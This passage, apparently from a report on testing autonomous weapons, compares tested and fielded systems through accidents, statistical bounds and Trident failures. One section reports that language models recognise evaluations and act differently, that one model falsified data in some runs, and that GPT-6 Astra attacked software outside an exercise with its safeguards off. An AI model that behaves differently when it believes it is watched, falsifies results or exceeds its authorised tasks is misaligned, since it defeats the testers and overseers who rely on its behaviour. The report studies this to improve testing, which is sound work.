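The investigation of the June accident led to the clearest changes. Manson reports that engineers added a physical button to the drone boats to block accidental commands, and made the boats prominently display their current mode. Rival companies were also to start sharing safety lessons. These measures address a wrong command and a tow crew that can't tell whether the autonomy is on, but not a single fault that stops a group of boats or a moving boat that fails to avoid a stationary one. The Navy does not appear to have published findings on the May or July events.

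The Navy has kept using the boats. In March 2026, a Reuters report that NDTV published as *US Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats In Conflict With Iran* quoted a military spokesperson as saying that the GARC had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles on patrols during the war with Iran. That is an average of about 5 knots, so the figures are little evidence of how the boats behave at high speed in a group. One unnamed source told Reuters that another GARC had recently become inoperable in a failed test in the Middle East. The spokesperson declined to comment on test setbacks.

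Manson writes that in 2025 Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. On 17 July 2026 a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the hulk of USS Peleliu, a retired amphibious assault ship, off Hawaii. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026), the warhead worked as designed and blew a substantial hole at the waterline. The test therefore included the impact and explosion that practice torpedo firings leave out. But the target was an empty hulk, and only one drone attacked while another filmed, so the test did not show how a larger group would behave if some boats stopped on the way.

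American forces had already used three Corsair drone boats that month to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran. Both types of boat that apparently collided in July 2025 are therefore now in armed use.

### What a stop costs in combat

An idle boat on a test range can wait for a tow, but near an enemy coast there may be nobody to fetch it, and it may be easy to destroy or capture. *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Iran captured a US Navy underwater drone, Anduril's Dive-LD, in September 2026. That capture may not have involved an automatic stop, but an idle surface boat could also be captured. Trevithick notes that the Navy's drone was designed to be risked in contested waters. A navy may accept such losses if the boats are cheap and hold few secrets, but it still needs to know how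 many boats it is likely to lose because they stopped.

That number can be hard to see in test results. Suppose exactly 13 of 30 boats idle, all stopping as designed. A range safety officer could correctly record that the safeguard worked every time, but a commander who needed the boats to reach a target would have lost 43% of them before the enemy fired. If the fielded boats keep the same safeguard, those 13 stops are mission failures. If engineers plan to remove it, the results for those boats are censored, and analysts need to find out what the boats would have done with the inputs they rejected.

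Combat may also trigger the safeguard more often. An enemy could stop a boat by jamming its control link if the boat idles when it loses that link, just as some missiles destroy themselves when they lose the range's signal. Anduril says that intense electronic warfare early in the war in Ukraine left many drones with effective hit rates of only 10 to 15%. Those were mostly aircraft, so the figure can't be applied to boats, but it suggests that boats would stop this way less often in tests on a range with clear radio signals than in combat.

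In combat, the boat might do better to continue to its last approved destination or turn for home. On a range, continuing could send a boat with faulty inputs into a crewed vessel, so the safety staff would have good reason to insist that it stop. The Navy could use one setting for tests and another for war, but it would then need another way to test the wartime setting around other vessels.

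## Software and interlocks that exist only in the test

If a drone boat must stop when its inputs fail on a range but carry on in combat, it needs different software settings for tests and for war. The software set up for the range is a test build, which differs from the fielded version. Two boats with different builds can look identical, whereas a torpedo's practice head is visible on inspection.

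### What a test build changes

Range staff often want the software to carry out an attack without anything leaving the aircraft or ship. In a simulated release, the software runs as far as the command to fire, and another program then reports that the weapon has gone. The American missile defence test of June 2025 simulated its interception in much the same way. The simulated report may be simpler than the real event. An aircraft that drops a 100-kilogram bomb from one wing becomes lighter on that side, and its autopilot has to correct for the imbalance. A bomb can also stick to its rack, but if the simulation always reports a clean release, the code for dealing with a stuck bomb never runs.

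Engineers can also lock out arming, so that the weapon never enters the state in which it could explode. All software that runs only in that state then goes untested, including any check that would disarm the weapon again. Such a lock can fail, as one did on the drone boat that capsized its towboat.

Other changes are to data, such as the range boundaries that planners load into a watchdog. If the weapon's own route planner also reads those boundaries, it may never generate the routes it would generate in war. A single build can combine several of these changes, as the build used on the CODE drone flights did.

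Engineers can make the changes in a separate program or with a setting in one common program. A setting keeps most of the code the same, which makes the test more representative, but somebody can leave it set wrongly. A weapon used in combat with the test setting on would never arm, and a weapon tested with it off would be live on the range.

### How logging can hide a fault

Extra logging can change how software behaves, even though it only copies data. Writing a log entry takes time, and when a computer does several things at once, a short delay can change which of two events comes first. Programmers call this the probe effect.

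Suppose two processes in a torpedo share a record of the target's position. The tracking process has just rejected a decoy 2,000 metres east and 500 metres north of the launch point, and found a submarine 1,000 metres east and 1,500 metres north of it. It writes the new easting 10 milliseconds into its cycle and the new northing at 12 milliseconds. The guidance process reads both numbers together, as soon as it has finished its other work. Logging delays this read by 3 milliseconds. The table shows the result for two versions of the software that differ only in how long the other work takes.

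| Software | Guidance reads at | Position it gets | What is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, no logging | 11 ms | 1,000 m east, 500 m north | Nothing |
| Version A, with logging | 14 ms | 1,000 m east, 1,500 m north | The submarine |
| Version B, no logging | 8 ms | 2,000 m east, 500 m north | The decoy, until the next cycle |
| Version B, with logging | 11 ms | 1,000 m east, 500 m north | Nothing |

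A guidance process that reads between the two writes gets the new easting with the old northing, a point 1,000 metres from both objects. In version A, logging hides this fault on the range, and the fault reappears when engineers remove the logging for the fielded weapon. In version B, logging causes a failure that the fielded weapon would not have. On a real computer the times vary slightly from cycle to cycle, so the fault would occur in some cycles and not in others.

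One wrong reading may do little harm if guidance corrects it in the next cycle. It does more harm if the software responds with something irreversible, such as ending the attack because it calculates that the target is in a forbidden area. Making guidance wait until the tracker has written both numbers fixes the problem, with or without logging.

Tools that record a program's execution in detail can disturb it far more than a few log entries do. Kasikci, Cui and colleagues (2017) note that the best general recorders for programs running on several processors could triple the running time in the worst case. Mozilla's recorder, rr, runs parallel tasks one at a time, which may hide faults that occur only when the tasks run simultaneously.

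Testers can also use this effect deliberately, inserting delays to provoke race conditions that would otherwise be rare. But for a weapon, the simplest protection is to leave the logging in the fielded version, so that its timing in combat matches its timing on the range. Engineers would still have to check what happens when the log fills up, because it may have to record for longer in a war than in a test.

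### The fault that blew fuses on the Therac-20

A race of this kind killed patients in the 1980s. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they assembled from public documents.

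The machine could treat a patient with electrons directly, or fire a beam roughly a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. In March and April 1986, two patients at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, received the strong beam without the target in place:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and moved on to the end of the form.
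2. The software began setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about 8 seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, went back, corrected it and returned to the end of the form before the 8 seconds were up.
4. The routine that set the magnets checked for changes only during the first part of the delay, so it missed the correction. The routine that positioned the turntable used the corrected entry.
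5. The machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with the turntable set for electrons.

The first of these patients was due to receive 180 rads and probably got between 16,500 and 25,000. Both patients died. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the first accident. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked out that the fault appeared only when the operator edited quickly. An experienced operator was fast enough to trigger it, but someone testing the machine carefully might never edit that fast.

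The older Therac-20 had the same software error. After the Tyler accidents became known, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, re-examined a Therac-20 that blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever new students started using it, and found that certain patterns of editing were the cause. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and kept it from turning on in an unsafe state, so the error was only a nuisance.

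AECL did not duplicate all of these hardware protections in the Therac-25, because it expected the computer to provide the same protection. AECL's 1983 safety analysis stated that testing on a hardware simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and added, "Any residual software errors are not included in the analysis."

The Therac-20's clean record, like that of an AI agent flown with its filter on, was hardly evidence about the software alone. If a weapon's test build blocks unsafe releases, its successful tests are likewise hardly evidence of how it will behave once engineers remove the block. Each blown fuse on the Therac-20 showed that the software had issued a dangerous command. Testers who log every time an interlock acts, as they can with a watchdog, would have the same kind of clue before the interlock is removed.

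Missing interlocks were only part of the cause of the Therac-25 accidents. The last overdose, at Yakima in Washington State, came from a different error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a check on the turntable. Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 accidents unusual because they involved coding errors. They write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions or conditions that the designers handled badly.

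### Emergency braking that Uber switched off

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 fits that more common pattern. The car that hit the pedestrian was a Volvo XC90 on which Uber was testing its own driving system, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Volvo sold the XC90 with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but neither worked while Uber's system was driving.

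Uber had technical reasons for this. The investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other. Volvo's braking unit also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent one to brake. Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat instead.

Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing, where the designers had not provided for pedestrians. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle and unknown object, and later classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier track, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

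KQED's *Uber self-driving car had disabled emergency brake system before fatal crash* reported preliminary findings that, 1.3 seconds before the impact, the software determined that hard braking was necessary. The later investigation put the time at 1.2 seconds. By design, the system then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and it gave the operator time to take over. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

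FenderBender's *Feds Take Uber to Task for Fatal 2018 Crash* (2019) reported that the operator was watching a television programme on a phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn, but she was alone. The safety board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", as quoted by CollisionWeek, for weak supervision of operators and poor assessment of the risks.

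Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but the result supports the view that the switched-off braking system could have saved her life. Uber kept Volvo's braking on when it resumed testing.

Weapon tests usually add protection that the fielded weapon lacks, but testing can also remove protection. Uber's test car lacked a protection that customers' cars had, because two automatic systems might have interfered with each other. A range could create the same problem by switching off a drone's collision avoidance so that it doesn't interfere with the test watchdog. If the watchdog then failed, the drone would be more dangerous on the range than in service. The test would also provide no evidence of how the drone's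 autonomy and collision avoidance work together, as they would in the fielded drone.

### Recognising a test, or reacting to something different

Software trained on examples could also behave differently because of signs that it is in a test. This can happen in several ways, only one of which involves recognising the test.

If a torpedo attacks a steel target from farther away than it would attack a real submarine, the target may be returning a stronger echo. The torpedo is then reacting to a different input, just as WIRE's electronics reacted to a slow power supply. Another possible explanation is that engineers trained the torpedo's neural network on range recordings in which a tracking signal always accompanied a stationary target. The network might have learned not to expect evasion when it detects that signal, even if nothing in the network represents "test".

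A system recognises a test only if it concludes from unrelated signs, such as the range's coordinates and an implausibly perfect simulated reply, that it is in a test, and this conclusion affects what it does. Any of these effects can make a range result misleading, but they need different remedies. Engineers can remove a tracking signal, but if a system recognises tests from many signs, removing one still leaves it the others.

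Developers call a system's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Researchers have studied it mostly in language models, AI systems that produce text and can also use software tools. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, which is how consistently a model behaves whether or not it treats the situation as a test. A model that recognised every test would not be a problem for testers if it always behaved the same way.

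In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment on whether a model's recognition that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers edited that text. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, reports that covert behaviour increased when they removed passages about being in an evaluation and decreased when they added such passages. The researchers changed only the reasoning, so the experiment is much better evidence of an effect than a comparison between two different tasks would be.

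### What measurements show in late 2026

Newer models mention being evaluated more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo tested Astra before its release in September 2026 and found such statements in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort the figure was 50.6%. In one Apollo task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless believed that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often mentioned being tested and Apollo had only three days.

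OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by replaying real programming tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the software tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6% of these replays and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. So the test recognition that the models wrote down probably doesn't explain the improvement, but recognition they didn't write down still could.

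Researchers can look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without writing that it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it covers distinguish evaluation from ordinary use at some of their internal layers. This doesn't establish that the models recognise a test, because test questions and ordinary requests are different texts, and a model might separate them as it separates poems from recipes. Anthropic's stricter measure requires the internal signal to be connected to a choice the model makes. cheema reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 showed evaluation awareness by that measure, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse.

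A model can behave worse in a test than in real use. In a November 2026 study, summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

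The models' reasoning suggests why. In some runs, the model correctly identified the test as one about respecting warnings, and 61.3% of those runs succeeded. In others, it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, and only 22.8% of those succeeded, presumably because a model looking for hidden instructions may treat a genuine warning as one. The study matched tests to real situations only approximately, and these percentages are correlations. Still, they give testers a reason not to assume that recognizing a test always improves a system's results.

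A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows how hard it is to tell whether a system has recognised a test or is only reacting to an input. peralice added a sentence to a programming task telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. With that sentence, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34% without it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Because the sentence announced the test, the experiment measured how the models responded to being told, not whether they could detect the test themselves. The result is tentative, as peralice says, because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task.

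Research is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Testers therefore can't use a high rate of recognition to judge how far to distrust a result.

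### Testing GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Astra that the public does not get, with the classifiers meant to block harmful computer attacks turned off. AISI gave the model difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk.

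*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra in what appears to be the same evaluation, 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. The card also reports that the behaviour appeared in 2 of 500 samples when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly.

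With the classifiers off, the tests show what the model may attempt, but not how often an attack would get past the safeguards on the public version. AISI said of similar tests in July that the conditions did not reflect how the public gets such models. If a classifier malfunctioned, the public version would be closer to the tested one, so the results still help anyone deciding how much to rely on that safeguard.

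The simulation is harder to allow for, and AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have been aware of it. Astra's reasoning often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If the model attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the tests would be much weaker evidence about real systems. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their authorised tasks. A system that acts more freely when it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous if that belief can be wrong.

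A test environment can also make a task easier by accident. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network, again with their safeguards off. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a wrongly configured router let them reach protected services without doing so, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

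### What this means for weapons

All these measurements come from language models doing programming, security or office tasks. None involved a weapon, so they are not evidence that any autonomous weapon recognises a test, nor that none could. They would be most relevant to a weapon that used a language model to plan its missions. They are much less relevant to a torpedo's homing software, which is more likely to behave oddly on a range because of a different echo than because it has recognised a test.

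Researchers often detect that a language model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning. This method would not work for many weapons, because a neural network that outputs only steering commands produces no such text. Engineers could instead replay sensor data recorded on the range to the same software, with and without the signs that exist only in tests, such as boundary coordinates or the signal from a safety unit. If the commands changed, the signs would have affected the software. To find out whether it recognised tests as such, engineers would then have to check whether quite different signs produced the same change.

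## How engineers argue from the tested weapon to the fielded one

Replaying sensor data with and without a test signal can show how that signal affected a weapon's software. But most weapons tested on a range differ from the fielded version in several ways at once, and engineers can't fire the unmodified weapon there for comparison, so they have to argue from partial evidence. One common form of argument is the assurance case, a document that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends assurance cases, among other methods.

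### Listing the exceptions

White and Tilney (2016), in *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems*, extend White's earlier procedure with rules for recording exceptions. For each test, engineers should:

1. Identify where the test departs from conditions that are critical to the mission.
2. Work out what kinds of flaw each departure could hide.
3. Define the worst outcome of each flaw.
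4. Consider whether a flaw would appear only in combination with some other missing condition.
5. Find evidence that clears each path to mission failure that the exception leaves unchecked.

The first step should cover more than hardware, as the testing of a small satellite, STEP Mission 1, shows. Engineers had confirmed that the ground station could send every type of command and read every type of telemetry, but they had not run these exchanges on a realistic timeline. The managers wanted more evidence, so they added a 12-hour test in vacuum with a representative sequence of activities. It exposed a flaw that nobody could have corrected in orbit. About 20 minutes after the second perigee (the lowest point of the orbit), data from the secondary instruments could overwrite data from the main one.

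White and Tilney would leave out exceptions that engineers can't credibly connect to a critical event or flaw. This keeps the list short, but it works only if the engineers have thought of the flaw. The WIRE team knew it was using a laboratory power supply, but it could have listed the supply as a critical exception only if someone had suspected that the electronics misbehaved at switch-on.

The guide also rejects the usual practice of rating a risk by multiplying its consequence by its likelihood. White and Tilney argue that engineers would have rated the flaws behind past mission failures as unlikely, and that a flaw either exists or does not. They conclude that a programme that insists on a probability should use 50% for every potential critical flaw. This can't be right as an estimate, because ten independent flaws at 50% each would give a 99.9% chance that at least one was present, and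 most space missions do not fail. The past failures are also a biased sample, because they leave out the unlikely flaws that turned out not to exist. The rule makes more sense as a way to stop managers from dismissing a fatal flaw as improbable.

The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance*, a list of tasks for space programmes, treats a critical fault that engineers have cleared only by analysis as a remaining risk for the whole programme. Engineers can include in an analysis only the factors they know about at the time, and they have to assume that the others don't matter.

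### Showing that added equipment does not interfere

Engineers can sometimes clear a telemetry unit or a recorder by showing that it cannot affect the weapon, mainly through power, data or timing. A separate battery keeps the unit from disturbing the weapon's power supply. A one-way connection lets the unit read the weapon's data without sending anything back. A separate processor keeps the unit from taking computing time from the guidance software, but engineers should still compare the timing of the weapon's commands with the unit connected and disconnected. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense notes that observing a running system typically adds some overhead.

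The unit may also affect the weapon through its weight, heat or radio emissions. The argument fails if the unit affects the weapon in a way nobody considered, so measurements of the complete weapon are better evidence than a wiring diagram.

Engineers can make this case more easily for one function at a time than for the whole weapon. Rogers (2001), in *Assessing the Adequacy of Ground Tests*, describes how APL did this for an early version of the Navy's SM-3 missile interceptor. Engineers tested many functions on inert missiles, which had representative hardware and software but no explosives. Rogers's rule is that the inert missile must be configured identically to the flight missile for any function tested only on the inert missile. An inert missile without a rocket motor can therefore provide evidence about how the missile receives its instructions from the ship, but not about how the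 motor ignites.

The engineers responsible for Aegis and the missile had defined 110 functions for the mission, from target launch to interception. Under APL's method, the assessors list for each function the equipment involved and everything they could observe that would show it working. Rogers insists that they write this second list without regard to what the planned tests measure. Otherwise the list tends to match the tests, and the assessors don't notice what the tests miss. When a safety device is added, the assessors can use the method to judge its effect on each function separately. For example, a transmitter near the seeker might affect target detection but not the fuze.

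Even a complete argument that a safety device does not interfere with a weapon holds only until the device intervenes. For example, a termination receiver with its own battery and antenna may have no effect on a missile for ten minutes and then destroy it.

### Firing paired rounds

American nuclear weapons raise the same problem in an extreme form, because a flight test must not produce a nuclear explosion. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, regularly takes weapons out of the stockpile. Engineers rebuild some of them as joint test assemblies, with substitutes for the nuclear material, and military crews drop them from aircraft or launch them on missiles. Some assemblies carry extensive telemetry to help engineers diagnose failures. Others, called high-fidelity assemblies, are built as close to the real warhead as possible and carry little instrumentation.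 They give less detail about a failure but better evidence of whether the ordinary weapon works.

If instrumented and plain rounds perform alike, the instrumentation probably has no large effect. This comparison assumes that both groups come from the same stock and fly under the same conditions, and small groups can miss faults. Suppose a telemetry unit hides a fault that would affect one fielded round in ten. If testers fired ten rounds without the unit, there would be about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that all ten would work and the fault would go unnoticed. Testers would need to fire 29 plain rounds to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

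An autonomous weapon fired without telemetry may still need a destruct receiver or a watchdog. Comparing it with a round that has telemetry would then show the effect of the telemetry but not of the safety equipment, because both rounds would carry that equipment.

### Bounding the effect of a monitor

A safety monitor that stays passive until it intervenes allows a more precise argument. Imagine flying each sortie twice, with the same wind, the same targets and the same random events, once with the monitor and once without. The two flights are identical until the monitor acts. If it never acts, they end the same way. Only the sorties with an intervention can have different outcomes, so

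|*P*(field) − *P*(test)| ≤ *P*(intervention)

Here *P*(field) is the chance of a hazard, such as crossing a boundary, on a sortie without the monitor, and *P*(test) is the chance of the same hazard with the monitor. The same bound applies to any other outcome, including a hit on the target.

Suppose the monitor never intervenes in 300 independent sorties. With 95% confidence, the chance of an intervention is no more than

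1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the two hazard rates differ by at most about one percentage point. If there were also no hazards in the 300 sorties, the fielded weapon's own hazard rate is at most about 1%. Every sortie on which the fielded weapon would cause a hazard has to show up in the test as either a hazard or an intervention, and there were none of either.

With six interventions in 40 sorties, as in the earlier drone example, the bound is weak because the true intervention rate could be as high as 27.5%.

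The bound depends on three conditions:

- The sorties have to resemble those the weapon will fly in use. If 5% of combat sorties involve a situation that never arose in the test, such as jamming, the weapon might cause a hazard on all of them. The limit would rise from 1% to about 6%.
- The monitor must have no side effects before it intervenes. If it delays messages, or if its boundary also appears in the weapon's route planner, the flights may differ from the start.
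- The controller must not have adapted to the monitor. An agent that trained with a safety filter may have learned to rely on it, as some did in the experiments by Hamilton and colleagues. Software that changes its behaviour when it detects the monitor breaks the same condition.

The second condition can fail without any sign in the record. A planner that has the boundary's location will steer away from it, so the watchdog will never have to act. Zero watchdog interventions would then look like excellent evidence, although the fielded weapon would have no such boundary to avoid.

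False alarms make the bound less useful but still valid, because every intervention counts whether or not the danger was real. A director who sets very cautious limits will therefore get safer flights but a weaker conclusion about the fielded weapon.

### Removing safeguards and replaying what they blocked

Testers can also remove one safeguard at a time and see what changes. This works well if each safeguard hides different faults in the weapon, but it can miss a fault that two safeguards both hide, because the one left in place still hides it.

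Suppose a drone's software begins a turn 200 metres before a boundary, at a bank of 45 degrees. During tests the drone has two safeguards, a speed cap of 30 metres per second and a watchdog that takes over before the drone can cross the boundary. With only the watchdog off, the drone needs about 92 metres to turn and stays inside. With only the cap off, it flies at 60 metres per second and needs 367 metres, but the watchdog stops it from crossing. It crosses only with both safeguards off, by about 167 metres. Testers who looked only at boundary crossings would conclude from the first two trials that neither safeguard was needed.

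Five safeguards can be switched on or off in 32 combinations. Statisticians can choose 16 to test that still separate the effects of each safeguard and each pair, if interactions among three or more safeguards are negligible. DOT&E continues to advocate this kind of designed experiment in its fiscal 2025 report. The range may still refuse the most informative combinations because they provide the least protection.

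Removing a safeguard can introduce a fault. White and Tilney describe a rocket launch for which programmers changed how the ground software kept time. In one rule, they left out the part that closed a valve shortly before lift-off. The valve stayed open and the mission failed, although the team had rehearsed the launch three times. Someone who deletes a watchdog's code from a weapon could make a similar mistake, so the final version needs its own tests.

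When a safeguard has to stay on, engineers can use a simulation to replay the commands it blocked, and check the simulation against the uninterrupted flights. In the watchdog example, if the simulation predicted all 34 uninterrupted flights correctly, that would support an accuracy of at least 92% with 95% confidence. But the weapon behaved well on those flights, and the simulation might be much worse at predicting the six that the watchdog interrupted.

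### Keeping the safeguard or restricting the weapon

If engineers leave the safeguard in the fielded weapon, the test results apply directly to that weapon under the conditions tested. This choice is easiest to make early. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists monitors added after initial development among the things that make safety harder to achieve.

The safeguard has drawbacks in combat. A monitor that aborts an attack when it loses satellite navigation might abort 1% of flights on the range and 40% of flights under jamming. An enemy who captures a monitor could study what makes it abort and try to reproduce those conditions. Encryption can protect a stop command, but it doesn't conceal a rule such as "stay away from red crosses", which an enemy could exploit by painting crosses on trucks.

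Alternatively, commanders can restrict the weapon to uses that the tests covered. A weapon tested over open desert in daylight, for example, might get approval only for those conditions. The guidebook includes a version of this, task-based certification, among its methods. Restricting use in this way assumes that users can tell whether they are within the limits. They can check the time of day, but they may not know whether a new kind of decoy is present. They may also be under pressure to ignore the limits. In 2014, the Mk 54's programme executive recommended unrestricted use after the operational test had shown the torpedo performing poorly in realistic scenarios.

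### A loitering munition with five differences

A hypothetical loitering munition, a small drone that circles over an area and dives on a target it finds, shows how these arguments fit together. The version tested on the range differs from the fielded one in five ways. For each difference, the table lists the fault it could hide, the team's evidence and what remains uncertain.

| Difference | Fault it could hide | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
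|---|---|---|---|
| Practice warhead with matching weight and balance | The fuze or explosive fails | Four live munitions, all successful, against an empty truck on a remote range | Four successes support a reliability of only 0.47 |
| Telemetry unit with its own battery and a one-way data connection | The unit changes timing or radio reception | Ten paired flights with only a small recorder, all successful | A fault affecting one munition in ten would escape notice 35% of the time |
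| Termination receiver | The munition would have recovered, or done harm, after the point of termination | No terminations in 60 flights | Up to 4.9% of flights could have ended in termination |
| Watchdog that stops attacks outside a target area | The munition attacks the wrong object | Two interventions in 60 flights | Up to about 10% of flights could involve an intervention |
| Range boundary in the route planner | The munition would fly to places it avoided on the range | The team moved the boundary into the watchdog alone before the 60 flights | Combat areas may produce other routes |

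The team first rates each difference between the tested weapon and the fielded one by the worst outcome it could cause. An attack on the wrong people is worse than a dud, so differences in the watchdog and the boundary rank highest.

In an earlier series of 40 flights, the route planner contained the boundary, and the watchdog never intervened. Those flights can't support the intervention bound, because the planner used information that the fielded munition would not have. After the team moved the boundary out of the planner, the watchdog intervened twice in 60 flights. The difference could be due to chance, since at that rate a series of 40 flights would have no interventions about a quarter of the time. Replaying the first 40 flights without the boundary in the planner would help to show whether it was.

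According to the records, the munition had begun to dive on a recovery truck on both interrupted flights, and the simulation predicts that it would have hit the truck each time. The team therefore has no good reason to call the interruptions false alarms. The rate of wrongful attacks could be as high as 10%, which is far too high for a place with civilians.

The team could keep the watchdog. It worked both times, but two successes support a reliability of only 0.22, so engineers would have to test it many more times on the bench and in flights designed to trigger it. They would also have to find out how it behaves under jamming, when it may be unable to determine whether the munition is inside the target area. Without the watchdog, commanders could restrict the munition to areas they are sure contain only enemy forces. That would make a wrongful attack less likely, but it would also make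 the munition less useful in a town, where commanders might want it most.

### Blaming a failure on the test

When a weapon fails a test, the people responsible for it can also use the differences between the tested and fielded versions to argue that the failure is not evidence about the fielded one. Two British firings of Trident, a submarine-launched nuclear missile, show how hard this claim is to check. Trident does not choose its own targets, but the argument would be the same for a weapon that does.

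HMS Vengeance fired an unarmed Trident missile off Florida in June 2016, a few weeks before Parliament voted to build new submarines to carry the missiles. The government did not disclose that anything had gone wrong. In January 2017, the Sunday Times reported that the missile had malfunctioned and might have veered towards the United States. An unnamed American official told CNN that the missile had diverted into the sea to destroy itself, an automatic response to a fault. The government said that the submarine and its crew had passed their tests and that the deterrent's effectiveness was not in doubt. The Defence Secretary, Michael Fallon, refused to give operational details.

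These statements did not attribute the failure to the test. They were about the submarine and its crew, whose role was largely over once the missile had launched, so they could be true even if the missile was faulty. If CNN's source was right, the missile's self-destruction ended the flight, but that would not explain the fault that led to it.

On 30 January 2024, HMS Vanguard fired another unarmed Trident off Florida, with the Defence Secretary, Grant Shapps, on board. Three weeks later, The Sun reported that the first-stage motor had not ignited and the missile had fallen into the sea close to the submarine. Shapps confirmed an "anomaly". He said it was "event-specific" and had no implications for the reliability of the other missiles, and he cited more than 190 successful Trident tests. Unnamed sources told British news organisations that the missile would have worked in a real firing.

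The official explanation may be correct. Test missiles do carry equipment that armed ones lack, and the government has good reasons to keep the details secret. But the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether the fault was in that equipment or in the missile itself. To establish the claim, investigators would have to identify the part that failed and show that armed missiles don't have it. They should also be able to reproduce the failure with the part installed and prevent it by removing the part.

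The 190 successes don't settle the matter, because those test missiles also carried equipment that armed ones lack. The government can fairly count the successes if the equipment normally makes no difference, and can set aside the failure if the equipment caused it. But it needs separate evidence that the equipment caused the failure. Britain and the United States draw their missiles from a shared pool, so investigators would also want to know whether American test missiles carry the same equipment and, if so, why it has not caused the same failure in American tests.

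Two successive British failures could be a coincidence. If each firing had a one-in-twenty chance of failing, both firings in a given pair would fail one time in 400. Those odds are weak evidence of a common cause, because people calculate them only after noticing the pair, and the reported failures happened at different stages of flight.

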